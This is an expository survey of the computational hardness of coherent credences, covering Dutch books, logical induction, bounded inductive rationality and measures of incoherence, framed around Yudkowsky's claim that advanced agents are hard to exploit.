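Finding those worlds is an NP-complete problem, so a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. This difficulty is expected, because the problem includes ordinary satisfiability, the question of whether a set of formulas can all be true together, as the case where every credence is 1. But Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove that the problem stays NP-complete even when every formula is an "or" statement with at most two parts, a case in which ordinary satisfiability is easy.

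The proof turns a colouring problem into a set of credences. Suppose an agent believes that somebody has coloured a map in red, green and blue so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour, but it hasn't seen the result. For each country, it gives each colour a credence of 1/3. It is certain that no country has two colours and that no neighbours match. These credences look sensible. If a correct colouring exists, they are coherent, because rotating its colours gives two more colourings, and weighting all three equally produces the agent's credences. If none exists, the credences are incoherent, because the agent's certainties rule out every world. The agent is therefore coherent exactly when the map has a three-colouring, and deciding whether it has one is an NP-complete problem.

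### Cheap coherence

Despite this hardness, a limited agent can be fully coherent if it chooses credences that fit together from the start. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) infers from the hardness that any limited agent, human or machine, can be coherent only up to a point. That doesn't follow, because the theorem is about checking credences that somebody hands you. Suppose an agent writes down a thousand worlds over the 50 propositions and sets its credence in any formula to the proportion of those worlds in which the formula is true. These credences are exactly coherent, and a computer can work out any of them in a moment.

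They are also poor opinions. The list leaves out nearly all of the 10¹⁵ worlds, so the agent is certain that a formula is false whenever it holds only in the missing ones. A well-informed bettor will win money from it on average, though he can never be sure of winning. A probability function that covers all the worlds would avoid this, but its prices may be hard to calculate. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues) studies an automated market maker that takes all its prices from one distribution over every outcome. It shows that pricing is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem in NP, even when traders can bet only in severely limited languages. Coherence therefore takes little computation until the agent must also have good opinions.

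### A sentence that no program can price

Even a short list of worlds doesn't help an agent that has opinions about all of arithmetic, or about what computer programs do. To be fully coherent, the agent must assign credence 1 to every sentence provable in arithmetic and credence 0 to every sentence refutable in it. No program can do this, however long it runs.

Suppose a program computes the agent's credence in any sentence. A second program, D, can run the first to find the agent's credence in the sentence "D prints yes". D then prints no if that credence is above one half, and yes otherwise. D always finishes, and a record of its run proves what it printed. The credence should therefore have been 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the agent is wrong either way.

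A bettor who has a copy of the agent can profit from this by running D, which takes only slightly longer than the agent takes to form its opinion. The agent could get this sentence right by thinking for longer, but someone could then build a new D around the improved agent.

Philosophers had already objected that the probability axioms demand logical omniscience, since they make anyone who is unsure of a logical truth incoherent. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic theory in which anything a person doesn't yet know to be false still counts as possible for that person. The statistician I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through thought alone, and called them dynamic. By that standard, nothing is wrong with the agent in Yudkowsky's example whose answer rises from 0.30 to 0.50 when someone mentions a lemma. (Logical induction, a later theory, asks only that no fast betting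 strategy can win unlimited amounts from the agent over time.)

### What an exploiter can confirm

If no probability function fits an agent's credences, some set of stakes makes the agent lose in every world. An exploiter has to find those stakes, and to be sure of a profit, he also has to know that they work.

*Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (Doty, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Let A be the event that the NASDAQ rises 1 per cent by Friday, and B the event that the S&P 500 does. A ticket pays one dollar if the event it names happens. A bettor can buy tickets on A for 40 cents and B for 50 cents, and sell tickets on "A and B" for 30 cents and "A or B" for 70 cents. He pays 90 cents and receives a dollar. On Friday his winnings exactly cover what he owes, whether both events happen, one does or neither does, so he keeps 10 cents.

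Doty proves that every check of this kind amounts to finding the largest number of tickets a bettor could have to pay out at once. Buying a ticket on A for 40 cents amounts to selling a ticket on "not A" for 60, so one can treat the bettor as having sold four tickets, on "not A", "not B", "A and B" and "A or B", for a total of $2.10. He could have to pay out at most two of them at once, so he owes at most $2 and is sure of 10 cents. Finding the world that makes as many formulas as possible true is the maximum satisfiability problem, or MaxSAT.

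With two propositions, a bettor can confirm a sure profit by checking only four worlds. With 50, he must still rule out every world in which he loses, while a sceptic can quickly refute his claim by naming one. Confirming a sure profit is as hard as any problem in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs. A coherent agent can therefore have a short proof that it is safe, consisting of its *m* + 1 worlds, but a bettor facing an incoherent agent may have no short proof that he will win.

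Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they designed betting exchanges. In *Betting Boolean-Style*, Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues describe an exchange where people trade tickets on arbitrary logical formulas and an auctioneer tries to match the orders without taking any risk. Matching wagers without risk is equivalent to finding arbitrage among them, as Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2007) point out in *Betting on Permutations*. Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues found that the auctioneer's problem is coNP-complete if he may fill part of an order, and harder still if he must fill all of it or none. If he may fill part of an order, the problem becomes easy when there are few enough underlying propositions for him to list every world.

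A bettor who can't confirm a sure profit might gamble anyway if he tests his bets in a million randomly chosen possible worlds and wins in all of them. But the real world isn't chosen at random, so he could still lose, and he would need enough capital to cover the loss.

### Small books and short cycles

Many inconsistencies are much easier to find. Suppose three judges will each vote yes or no, and an agent will pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if the first and second judges disagree, and the same for each of the other two pairs. Any two of these prices are consistent, but all three together are not, because with only two possible votes, at most two of the three pairs can disagree. A bettor who sells the agent all three tickets collects $2.70 and pays out at most $2.

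Dragonevskiy notes that if a book can involve only a fixed number of propositions, one can check every book in polynomial time. An agent with prices on 1,000 propositions has about 166 million sets of three, which a computer can check quickly. It has about 8 trillion sets of five and more than 10²³ sets of ten, so even a modest increase in the size of the books can make a complete search impractical.

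Circular preferences are even easier to find. If an agent strictly ranks every pair of options, any cycle in its preferences implies a cycle of three. If the shortest cycle had more than three steps, it would include some A preferred to B and B preferred to C. If the agent preferred C to A, those three would already form a cycle. If it preferred A to C, leaving out B would give a shorter cycle. Either way, the original cycle wouldn't be the shortest. When the agent leaves some pairs unranked, the shortest cycle may be longer, but standard search methods find a cycle in time roughly proportional to the number of ranked pairs, and 1,000 options have fewer than half a million pairs. (Economists look for such cycles in shopping records when they calculate a money pump index.) The search gets hard only when the options are themselves combinations. A product with 50 optional features comes in about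 10¹⁵ versions, too many to ask an agent about.

### Can the agent remove whatever humans can predict?

Yudkowsky argues that a more powerful agent could do any calculation that reveals an inconsistency to humans, so it will have corrected itself first. The complexity results explain why an advanced agent would still have inconsistencies, but they mostly support him, because they suggest that the ones it can't find will usually be too hard for humans to find as well. The agent can also wait until someone offers a bet, then check that bet against the others on offer and the ones it already holds, instead of searching all its opinions in advance. When the bettor offers the third ticket on the judges, the agent can find the trap by checking only those three tickets.

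However, an exploiter can sometimes build a question from an answer he already knows. Suppose a bettor picks two 300-digit prime numbers at random, multiplies them, and shows the agent only the product. He asks how likely it is that the smaller factor ends in 7. Long primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so the agent says 0.25. No known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time, but the bettor already knows them. He offers to trade a ticket that pays one dollar if the smaller factor ends in 7. If it does, he buys the ticket from the agent for 25 cents, and if it doesn't, he sells the ticket to the agent for 25 cents.

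Arithmetic determines the factor's last digit, so the bettor profits in every possible world, and the agent's 0.25 violates full coherence. Humans can predict this violation and its size, but the agent can't do the calculation needed to correct it. Yudkowsky infers that the agent can repair a violation because humans can predict it. That inference fails here because factoring the product of two primes is much harder than multiplying them. He could reply that the bettor has inside information, and that a suitable standard of rationality for limited agents wouldn't count 0.25 as a mistake. This seems right, but he doesn't have such a standard yet.

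The agent can still protect its money by refusing to bet about a number with the person who chose it, or by setting its buying price at zero and its selling price at a dollar. So the example is stronger evidence against the claim that humans can't predict an advanced agent's incoherence than against the claim that they can't profit from it.

The agent can also benefit from greater computing power. Braverman and Pasricha argue in *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* that some financial contracts are intractable to price even when nobody has private information and no seller is trying to cheat. This could give an advantage to whichever party has more computing power, presumably the advanced agent in Yudkowsky's scenario.

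### Acting as if

An expected-utility maximiser has to find the best act as well as have coherent credences. The usual reply to the objection that this is intractable is that the agent only has to act as if it had done the calculation. The cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford make this defence for models of the human mind, comparing people to birds, which fly without knowing any aerodynamics. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, reply that the behaviour itself is intractable to produce, whatever method the agent uses.

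Suppose somebody offers $100 for a correct three-colouring of a map and charges $1 to enter. A fully coherent agent is certain of every logical truth, so it knows whether a correct colouring exists. If it acts as an expected-utility maximiser in every case, it enters exactly when there is one. Anyone who watched it could use its choices to solve an NP-complete problem, however it worked internally. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, state the general result that no polynomial-time process picks an act with the highest expected utility in every situation.

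Van Rooij and colleagues consider five things that "as if" might mean. The behaviour might come from a physical process that isn't computation, but claims that soap bubbles or proteins quickly solve NP-hard problems have not held up. Unconscious or neural processing makes no difference, because the result covers every algorithm. Evolution or learning might have worked out the answers beforehand, but an agent that meets endless new situations can't store an answer for each one. If the agent relies on rules of thumb, its choices differ from a maximiser's in infinitely many cases, and the model is wrong about those. The agent might also approximate the maximiser, but they think this is usually just as hard.

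Rich and colleagues examine three theories in which evolution gives minds methods of choosing that need little computation, such as a set of simple rules. They prove that finding a suitable set of methods is itself an intractable problem.

### Typical cases, coarse descriptions and approximation

If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, NP-hardness means that no method is fast on every case. It does not imply that the cases an agent usually meets are hard. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a fast method for checking credences in two-part formulas when the links between propositions form no loops. When the links do form loops, they suggest starting with a few worlds and repeatedly adding whichever one most improves the fit, and they report "considerable promise" in early trials.

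Van Rooij and colleagues accept a version of this reply. Just as a bird flies well in normal air but can't fly in every conceivable storm, an agent may match a maximiser on the inputs it normally gets. They regard "as if" as harmless when it means only this. The reply works well for waste without an adversary, because nothing is searching for the agent's worst cases. An exploiter might search for them, and the example of the bettor with the two primes shows that an exploiter can sometimes construct a hard case with little effort.

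Another reply is that the agent can describe the world coarsely. Ten propositions give only 1,024 worlds, and a computer can calculate the expected utility of each act by going through them all. But an agent that uses a different small model for each decision may be incoherent across decisions. If it considers the three judges two at a time, each of its models is consistent, but it still buys all three tickets.

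Approximation is easy for some questions and hard for others. To estimate the probability of a formula, an agent can draw 10,000 worlds at random from its probability function and use the fraction in which the formula is true. That fraction will usually be within 0.01 of the exact probability. If the agent uses the same 10,000 worlds for every formula, its credences are also exactly coherent.

This method breaks down when the agent must take account of rare evidence. Suppose it treats 50 propositions as independent coin tosses. A complicated formula about them is true in none of the possible outcomes or in at least one, so its probability is either zero or at least 2⁻⁵⁰. A light comes on if the formula is true or if a separate fault, with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, occurs. Suppose the agent sees the light come on. If the formula can't be true, the fault must have occurred. If it can be true, the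 probability of a fault is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ divided by 2⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero. Even an estimate of that probability that was off by 0.4 would therefore show whether the formula can be true, so a fast way of making such estimates would solve every problem in NP quickly. If the formula is true in very few outcomes or none, the light would almost certainly never come on in 10,000 random draws.

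Calculating exact probabilities in a belief network, a diagram of how uncertain events depend on one another, is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby that approximating them is NP-hard too. Van Rooij's group accepts that some intractable functions have good, fast approximations, but thinks these are exceptions, so anyone who says an agent approximately maximises expected utility has to show that the approximation is feasible for the decisions in question.

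## What does safety from every polynomial-time trader require in the long run?

A bettor who runs an agent's own program before betting on the sentence "D prints yes" needs slightly more computing time than the agent. Suppose instead that the agent has more time than any bettor, as Yudkowsky assumes of an advanced AI. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) works out what safety then requires of a reasoner that posts prices on mathematical claims every day and revises them as it thinks. Such a reasoner is called a logical inductor if no fast betting strategy can make unlimited winnings from it at limited risk. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this condition and proves that the prices of any logical inductor become fully coherent in the limit.

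### Prices, proofs and traders

On each day *n*, the reasoner gives every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, a price from 0 to 1. The price is for a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and anyone can buy or sell tickets at that price. A slow process of deduction publishes theorems over time. In the standard example, it has published every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters by day *n*, so a claim whose shortest proof is long stays unsettled for a long time.

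A trader is a rule that turns the day and the price history into buy and sell orders. The rule for day *n* must be computable in time polynomial in *n*. The orders can be any size.

To judge how a trader is doing, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every world that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. They apply only the logic of "and", "or" and "not", so a world may contain a hidden contradiction until deduction exposes it. Let *H*ₙ(*w*) be the net value, in world *w*, of everything the trader has bought and sold by day *n*, counting the cash it has paid and received. The trader exploits the reasoner if, over all days and all worlds still possible on those days,

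*H*ₙ(*w*) never falls below some fixed amount −*b*, but has no upper limit.

Suppose the reasoner prices Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, at 0.40 every day, and prices its negation at 0.40 too. Each day, a trader buys one ticket on each for a total of 80 cents. Exactly one of the two tickets pays $1 in every possible world, so the trader gains 20 cents without waiting for a proof. After *n* days it has gained 0.20*n* dollars in every possible world. It risks nothing and its winnings grow without bound, so it exploits the reasoner.

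If the gap halved every day, this trader would win at most 40 cents in total. But another trader could buy 3ⁿ pairs of tickets on day *n* and still win without limit, since the purchase carries no risk. The two prices must therefore approach a total of one dollar, and do so quickly. (If they added up to more than a dollar, a trader would sell both.)

In terms of relative unexploitability, the adversary class is every polynomial-time trader, with full access to the prices and unlimited capital, and the tolerance is any finite amount. The condition is stricter than a ban on Dutch books because it counts possible winnings as well as guaranteed ones. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute some sentence, and its price falls towards zero. A trader buys one ticket when the price drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than a dollar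 in total. Deduction never rules out the worlds where the sentence is true, and in those worlds each ticket is worth a dollar, so the trader's possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor's price for such a sentence therefore stays above zero in the limit, even though a price of zero would not expose it to a sure loss.

### What the prices learn

The price of each sentence must eventually settle. If it kept swinging from below 0.45 to above 0.55 and back, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 10 cents on every swing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the final prices are coherent. Every theorem has a price of 1, every refutable sentence has a price of 0, and the prices of all other sentences obey the laws of probability. No program can compute these final prices, because no program can be fully coherent about arithmetic, but a logical inductor approaches them.

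Getting theorems right in the limit is easy. A reasoner could price every sentence at zero until a proof appears, then raise it to a dollar. A logical inductor must do better, because traders can profit from patterns before anyone proves the individual cases. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and each input takes ten times as long to run as the one before. Let the *n*th sentence be that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*. A trader waits until the *n*th sentence costs less than 95 cents on day *n*, buys it, holds it until deduction confirms it, then looks for another. It never has more than a dollar at risk, and it makes at least 5 cents each time. So the price of the *n*th sentence must be close to a dollar by day *n*, even if the proof will not arrive until day 10ⁿ. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust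 Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

The reasoner may still have no idea which of the three outputs will appear, but its prices for them eventually add up to about a dollar. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying or selling all three.

Where fast methods can find no pattern, the prices approach the right frequencies. If they can find none in the late digits of π, for example, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10. The reasoner is also calibrated, in that about 80 per cent of the sentences it prices near 0.80 turn out to be true, provided that this proportion settles down. It may never settle if sentences come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each batch is all true or all false depending on whether an unpredictable digit of π is even or odd. The right price for each sentence is then 0.50, but each large batch makes up about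 90 per cent of all the sentences so far, so the proportion that are true keeps swinging.

In Yudkowsky's example, an agent's credence in a theorem rises when somebody mentions a lemma. If a polynomial-time rule could keep predicting such rises, a trader would use it to buy beforehand, and a logical inductor's prices would come to include the rise in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's price for a sentence approaches the price it expects to set later. Its prices still move when it finds a useful lemma, but in the long run no polynomial-time rule can predict the direction. Logical induction is therefore a serious candidate for the standard of limited rationality that Yudkowsky could not specify.

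### Setting prices that no trader can beat

The algorithm works out what traders will do before it sets its prices. The size of a trader's order must change continuously with the price. So if a single trader buys a sentence at low prices and sells it at high ones, there is a price in between at which it does neither, and the algorithm chooses that price. If the trader buys at every price, the algorithm sets the price at a dollar, and if it sells at every price, the algorithm sets the price at zero, so the trader cannot profit. When a trader deals in many sentences, Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, guarantees that a suitable list of prices exists. The algorithm searches for a close approximation to that list, which limits the trader's gain on day *n* to 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world, so the trader gains less than a dollar over all time.

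Traders' orders must vary continuously with price because of sentences such as "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader that could switch abruptly would buy this ticket below 50 cents, sell it at 50 cents or above, and win every time. A continuous trader's order must pass through zero somewhere near 50 cents, and the algorithm sets the price there.

To resist every trader at once, the algorithm pools them into a trading firm, which adds one trader each day. In a simplified version, the algorithm scales back each trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than a dollar. The firm then copies the first trader's orders at half size, the second's at a quarter, the third's at an eighth, and so on. If the fifth trader could win without limit, the firm could too, because one thirty-second of an unlimited amount is still unlimited and the firm would lose less than a dollar on the other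 traders combined. But the algorithm keeps the firm's winnings below a dollar, so no trader can win without limit.

This approach also protects against some bettors who know the answer to their own question. The bettor who multiplied two secret primes and then asked about the factors could not keep winning if he chose the primes with a fixed polynomial-time program, because the algorithm would run that program too and compute which side of the bet he was about to take. If he chose them by rolling dice in private, he would fall outside the adversary class, because traders in this theory have no private information.

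The algorithm is extremely slow because it finds its prices by brute force. If traders trade on ten sentences and prices are in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰ possible lists of prices, and the algorithm may have to check each list in 1,024 worlds. The required precision also rises every day.

A cleverer search could save some of this time, but no logical inductor can run in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could compute in advance the inductor's price for the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". The trader would then place a fixed order to buy if that price was going to be below 50 cents and to sell otherwise. It would make at least 50 cents each time, and the continuity rule wouldn't stop it, because a fixed order doesn't depend on the posted price. The reasoner must therefore be able to do calculations that the traders can't. Garrabrant and colleagues note that one could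 restrict the traders further, for instance to about *n*² steps on day *n*, and get a faster reasoner that learns fewer patterns.

A converse result covers reasoners that use some other method. Any prices that satisfy the criterion are also the prices of some market in which every polynomial-time trader takes part with a limited budget. The proof adds a participant whose orders are the exact reverse of everyone else's combined, so that purchases and sales balance at the given prices. Since the others' winnings are limited, so are this participant's losses, and it can keep trading forever if it starts with enough money. A reasoner that is safe from these traders thus has prices like those of a market, but it needn't have a utility function or preferences between outcomes.

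### What a guarantee about the limit leaves out

A logical inductor can be wildly wrong for any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing its prices on finitely many days never affects whether it satisfies the criterion. It would still be a logical inductor if every price were set to zero on each of the first million days. Traders would make a great deal of money on those days, but only a finite amount, which the criterion allows.

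Someone who bets against the reasoner every day for 80 years trades on about 30,000 days. His winnings must be finite, so the logical induction criterion permits them, however large they are. This is a serious limitation for a theory about humans and advanced AI. The criterion also can't be used to test a real system, because any finite record of prices is compatible with both satisfying and violating it. Yudkowsky claimed that humans will not find large inconsistencies in the agents they actually meet, but "Logical Induction" shows only that a stronger reasoner can learn to remove every inconsistency that weaker ones could exploit forever, not that it will have done so by any particular date.

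Even the algorithm's finite bounds can be enormous. The simplified trading firm scales down the fortieth trader's orders by a factor of 2⁴⁰. The firm wins less than a dollar and its other traders together lose less than a dollar, so the fortieth trader's scaled-down winnings are less than two dollars. The bound on its winnings before scaling is therefore about two trillion dollars.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about, and the known bounds on how fast it learns are poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. Developers therefore can't use the theory to predict when a system with a known amount of computing power will become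 hard to exploit.

AI safety researchers have also questioned whether the criterion picks out the right reasoners. One found it troubling that a reasoner would fail the criterion if it posted the final, perfectly coherent prices every day from the start. It would fail because the criterion counts possible winnings. Suppose the axioms leave open a series of claims, each independent of the ones before. A trader can build a long conjunction by always adding whichever side of the next claim the fixed prices make less likely, so that the price of the conjunction at least halves each time. The trader spends 50 cents when the price has fallen to a quarter of a dollar, 25 cents when it has fallen to a sixteenth, and so on. It spends less than a dollar in all, but it buys 2 tickets, then 4, then 8, and no theorem ever rules out the worlds where they all pay. A reasoner that was still learning would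 notice the trader's pattern and stop the price from falling so far.

It seems strange for a standard of rationality to rule out the beliefs it leads reasoners towards. A defender of the theory found this puzzling but not damning, and described a weaker criterion, from unpublished work, that allows constant prices. As he recalled, the two criteria agree about any method that works for every possible process of deduction, and differ only about methods tailored to one process. He thought the paper should have concentrated on methods that work for every process, because a reasoner built for a single one might succeed through foreknowledge instead of learning. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to Garrabrant and colleagues' own algorithm, which works for any process of deduction that a computer can run.

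### From prices to choices

A logical inductor only sets prices. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) reject the approach of using those prices as probabilities and choosing the act with the highest expected utility, because the agent would also need to know what would happen if it took an act that it is not going to take. They illustrate the difficulty with two options. One pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain 0.5 in this situation, and nothing otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew every logical truth would know which option it was about to take and see that the other was better, so it could not choose the best option. Choosing at random would avoid the problem, but they don't think rationality should require it.

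They instead consider an agent that faces a long series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and that finds out only what the option it took has paid. With each choice the agent states an estimate of its reward. A hypothesis is a rival rule that recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. If *e*ₜ is its estimate in round *t* and *r*ₜ its reward, then the average of *e*ₜ − *r*ₜ over the first *T* rounds must have no positive limit as *T* grows.
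- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its advice. Over those tests, the total of reward minus promise must fall without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a known amount *x* or the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1 and which it cannot predict better than chance. One hypothesis always recommends *x* and promises exactly *x*. This promise is always kept, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least *x*. Other hypotheses recommend the digit and promise amounts just below 0.5, such as 0.49 or 0.499, which the digit delivers on average. The agent's estimate must therefore also approach at least 0.5. To earn what it estimates, the agent must almost always take the digit when *x* is below 0.5 and take *x* when it is above 0.5.

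Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. In every round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(*n i*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*. The allowance adds up without limit, so even a discredited hypothesis can eventually bid enough to be tested again. But the total allowance per round shrinks to zero, so the agent's overestimates vanish on average.

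This agent needs far less extra running time over its hypotheses than a logical inductor does over its traders. If the hypotheses run within some time limit, the agent only needs to exceed that limit by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, the agent cannot run within the hypotheses' own time limit.

They prove that if in each round some option guarantees at least a certain reward, and a fast method can identify the option and the amount, then the agent's average reward will be at least the average of those guarantees in the limit. They describe this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. For example, an agent that can keep 0.5 each round by refusing a dealer's offer will average at least 0.5 in the long run.

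But this immunity covers only the average, and the definition forces the agent to keep losing occasionally. Suppose accepting the dealer's offer always pays nothing, and some hypothesis always recommends accepting and promises a reward of 1. This promise always exceeds a realistic estimate, so the agent must test the hypothesis infinitely often, and each test costs the agent 0.5. If the hypothesis were first on the list, the allowance above would cover about 30 such tests in the first million rounds and fewer than 60 in the first trillion. The dealer's winnings therefore grow without limit, though ever more slowly. No polynomial-time trader could do this to a logical inductor, because it can learn from theorems about bets that nobody made, while Oesterheld and colleagues' agent can learn about an option only by taking it.

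The theory does little to predict how such agents will behave towards each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Two boundedly rational inductive agents that play it repeatedly can settle into betrayal or cooperation, even though each aims only at its reward in the current round. More generally, they can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could also make the agents coherent in the way that logical inductors are.

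## What does safety from limited bettors require at a single moment?

The logical induction criterion allows any finite loss, so it sets no limit on how much a bettor could win from an agent today. Finding that limit requires calculating the largest sure profit a bettor could make from the agent's current credences. In the 1990s, statisticians worked out how to calculate this for bettors with no limits. More recent work restricts either the number of propositions a bettor can combine or the kind of proof that shows a bet is safe.

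### Profit per unit staked

A sure profit grows with the stakes, so a measure of incoherence has to divide it by the size of the bets. The agent that pays 60 cents each for one-dollar tickets on rain and on no rain is sure to lose 20 cents to a bettor who sells it both. Dividing that 20 cents by the $1.20 the agent has at risk gives a rate of profit of a sixth. Dividing by the 80 cents the bettor has at risk gives a quarter, and dividing by the tickets' $2 face value gives a tenth. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divide by what one side or the other has at risk, and their *Measures of incoherence* (2002) adds a neutral viewpoint.

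Dividing by face value gives the simplest mathematics. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this version to test AI forecasts. Let *p*ᵢ be the agent's credence in proposition *i*, and let *x*ᵢ be the number of one-dollar tickets on it that the bettor buys, with a negative number for tickets he sells. Let *w*ᵢ be 1 if the proposition is true in world *w* and 0 if it is false. The bettor looks for the largest *t* such that

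Σ *x*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ≥ *t* in every world *w*, with Σ |*x*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

The largest such *t* is his guaranteed profit per unit staked. This is a linear program with one constraint for each world.

Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who predicts a share's return, measured in standard deviations. The forecaster gives probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.0334. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the share does, and the bettor keeps about 0.011.

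### Profit as distance

The guaranteed profit also measures how far the credences are from being coherent:

guaranteed profit = min over coherent credences *q* of the largest gap |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|.

In the weather case, the nearest coherent credences are 0.50 and 0.50. Each differs from the agent's credence by 0.10, which equals the profit of 0.10.

We can see why the two quantities are equal by considering a game between the bettor and an opponent who picks the world and wants him to win as little as possible. The opponent may pick at random, which amounts to choosing coherent credences *q*, and the bettor's average gain is then Σ *x*ᵢ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ). By the minimax theorem, his average gain under best play is the same whoever moves first. If the bettor moves first, this gain is his guaranteed profit. If the opponent moves first, the bettor stakes everything on the proposition with the largest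 gap between *q*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ, so the opponent chooses the *q* that makes the largest gap as small as possible.

Schervish and colleagues developed the betting measure, and *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015) connected measures of this kind with distances. This connection makes the tolerance in relative unexploitability easy to interpret. If every credence is within 0.01 of its value in some coherent set, no bettor, however clever, can be sure of winning more than one cent per dollar of face value.

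But the measure reflects only the worst inconsistency. If the agent makes the same mistake about a horse race as about the weather, its score stays at 0.10, because a bettor who exploits both has to split his stake. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) therefore looks for a measure of how incoherent an agent's credences are as a whole.

### Bettors who combine only a few propositions

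Dragonevskiy considers a bettor who can combine at most *k* propositions in one book. The equality between profit and distance holds for each set of *k* propositions separately. The bettor's best sure profit is therefore the largest distance, over all such sets, between the agent's credences in the set and coherent ones. The agent is safe from this bettor exactly when its credences in every set of *k* propositions are coherent, even if different sets fit different probability functions. A larger *k* can only help the bettor, so the requirement for safety never loosens as *k* grows, and the strictest requirement is full coherence.

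Suppose again that three judges, A, B and C, each vote yes or no, but the agent is now certain that A and B will differ, that B and C will differ, and that A and C will differ. It therefore prices each of these statements at 1. Any two of them can be true together, so a bettor who combines only two can't be sure of winning anything.

But all three statements can't be true, so a bettor who sells the agent a third of a ticket on each collects 1, pays out at most 2/3 and gains at least 1/3. No other book guarantees more. If each judge is equally likely to be the odd one out, each statement has probability 2/3. These credences are coherent and exactly 1/3 away from the agent's.

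Similar examples exist for bettors who can combine more propositions. Suppose five judges sit in a circle and the agent is certain, for each pair of neighbours, that the two will disagree. Any four of these five statements can be true together, but all five can't, so only a bettor who combines all five is sure to win. His profit is 1/5. For any limit on how many propositions a bettor can combine, a circle with a large enough odd number of judges gives an example where the agent is safe from that bettor but still incoherent.

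An agent can also pass a low rung and still be far from coherent. Suppose there are 101 judges and the agent is certain that every pair will differ. A bettor who combines two statements can't be sure of any profit, but one who combines three can be sure of keeping 1/3 of what he collects. An unlimited bettor can spread his stake over all 5,050 pairs. At most 50 × 51 = 2,550 of them can differ, so he keeps at least 2,500/5,050 of what he collects, or almost half.

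An agent has a reason to climb the ladder even when no bettor is present. Dragonevskiy extends a known result about accuracy to every rung. If the agent moves to the nearest credences that pass a rung, measuring distance by the sum of squared differences, its total squared error falls in every possible world. For the three judges, each credence moves from 1 to 2/3. If two of the statements are true, the squared error falls from 1 to 2/3, and if none is true, it falls from 3 to 4/3.

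Dragonevskiy's paper is a single-author preprint from September 2026 that has had no external peer review. It restates known mathematics in betting terms. Computer scientists and statisticians already used ladders of this kind, known as local relaxations, to replace hard problems with easier ones that keep only some of the constraints. Dragonevskiy acknowledges this and says that only the translation into bettors and profits, and its consequences, are new.

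### Few propositions can still involve hard logic

The polynomial-time check for a fixed *k* works only if the computer is told which combinations of truth values are possible. Working this out can be hard even for one proposition, as when the agent prices a long formula at 0.50 without knowing that it is a contradiction. Dragonevskiy avoids this problem by assuming that the logical relations are known and allowing only books that match listed rules of inference, such as negation, conjunction and transitivity. But if the list omits some relations, an agent can pass every rung and still be incoherent.

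Small tolerances can also add up along a chain of reasoning. Suppose an agent accepts a chain of 20 steps, each of which follows from the one before. Its credence starts at 0.90 and drops by 0.02 at each step, so it reaches 0.50 at the conclusion. At any single step, a bettor can sell the agent a ticket on the premise and buy one on what follows from it. He gains 2 cents on two tickets, or 1 cent per unit staked. A bettor who knows more logic, and sees that the conclusion follows from the starting point, can make the same two-ticket trade on those two propositions and gain 40 cents, or 20 cents per unit staked.

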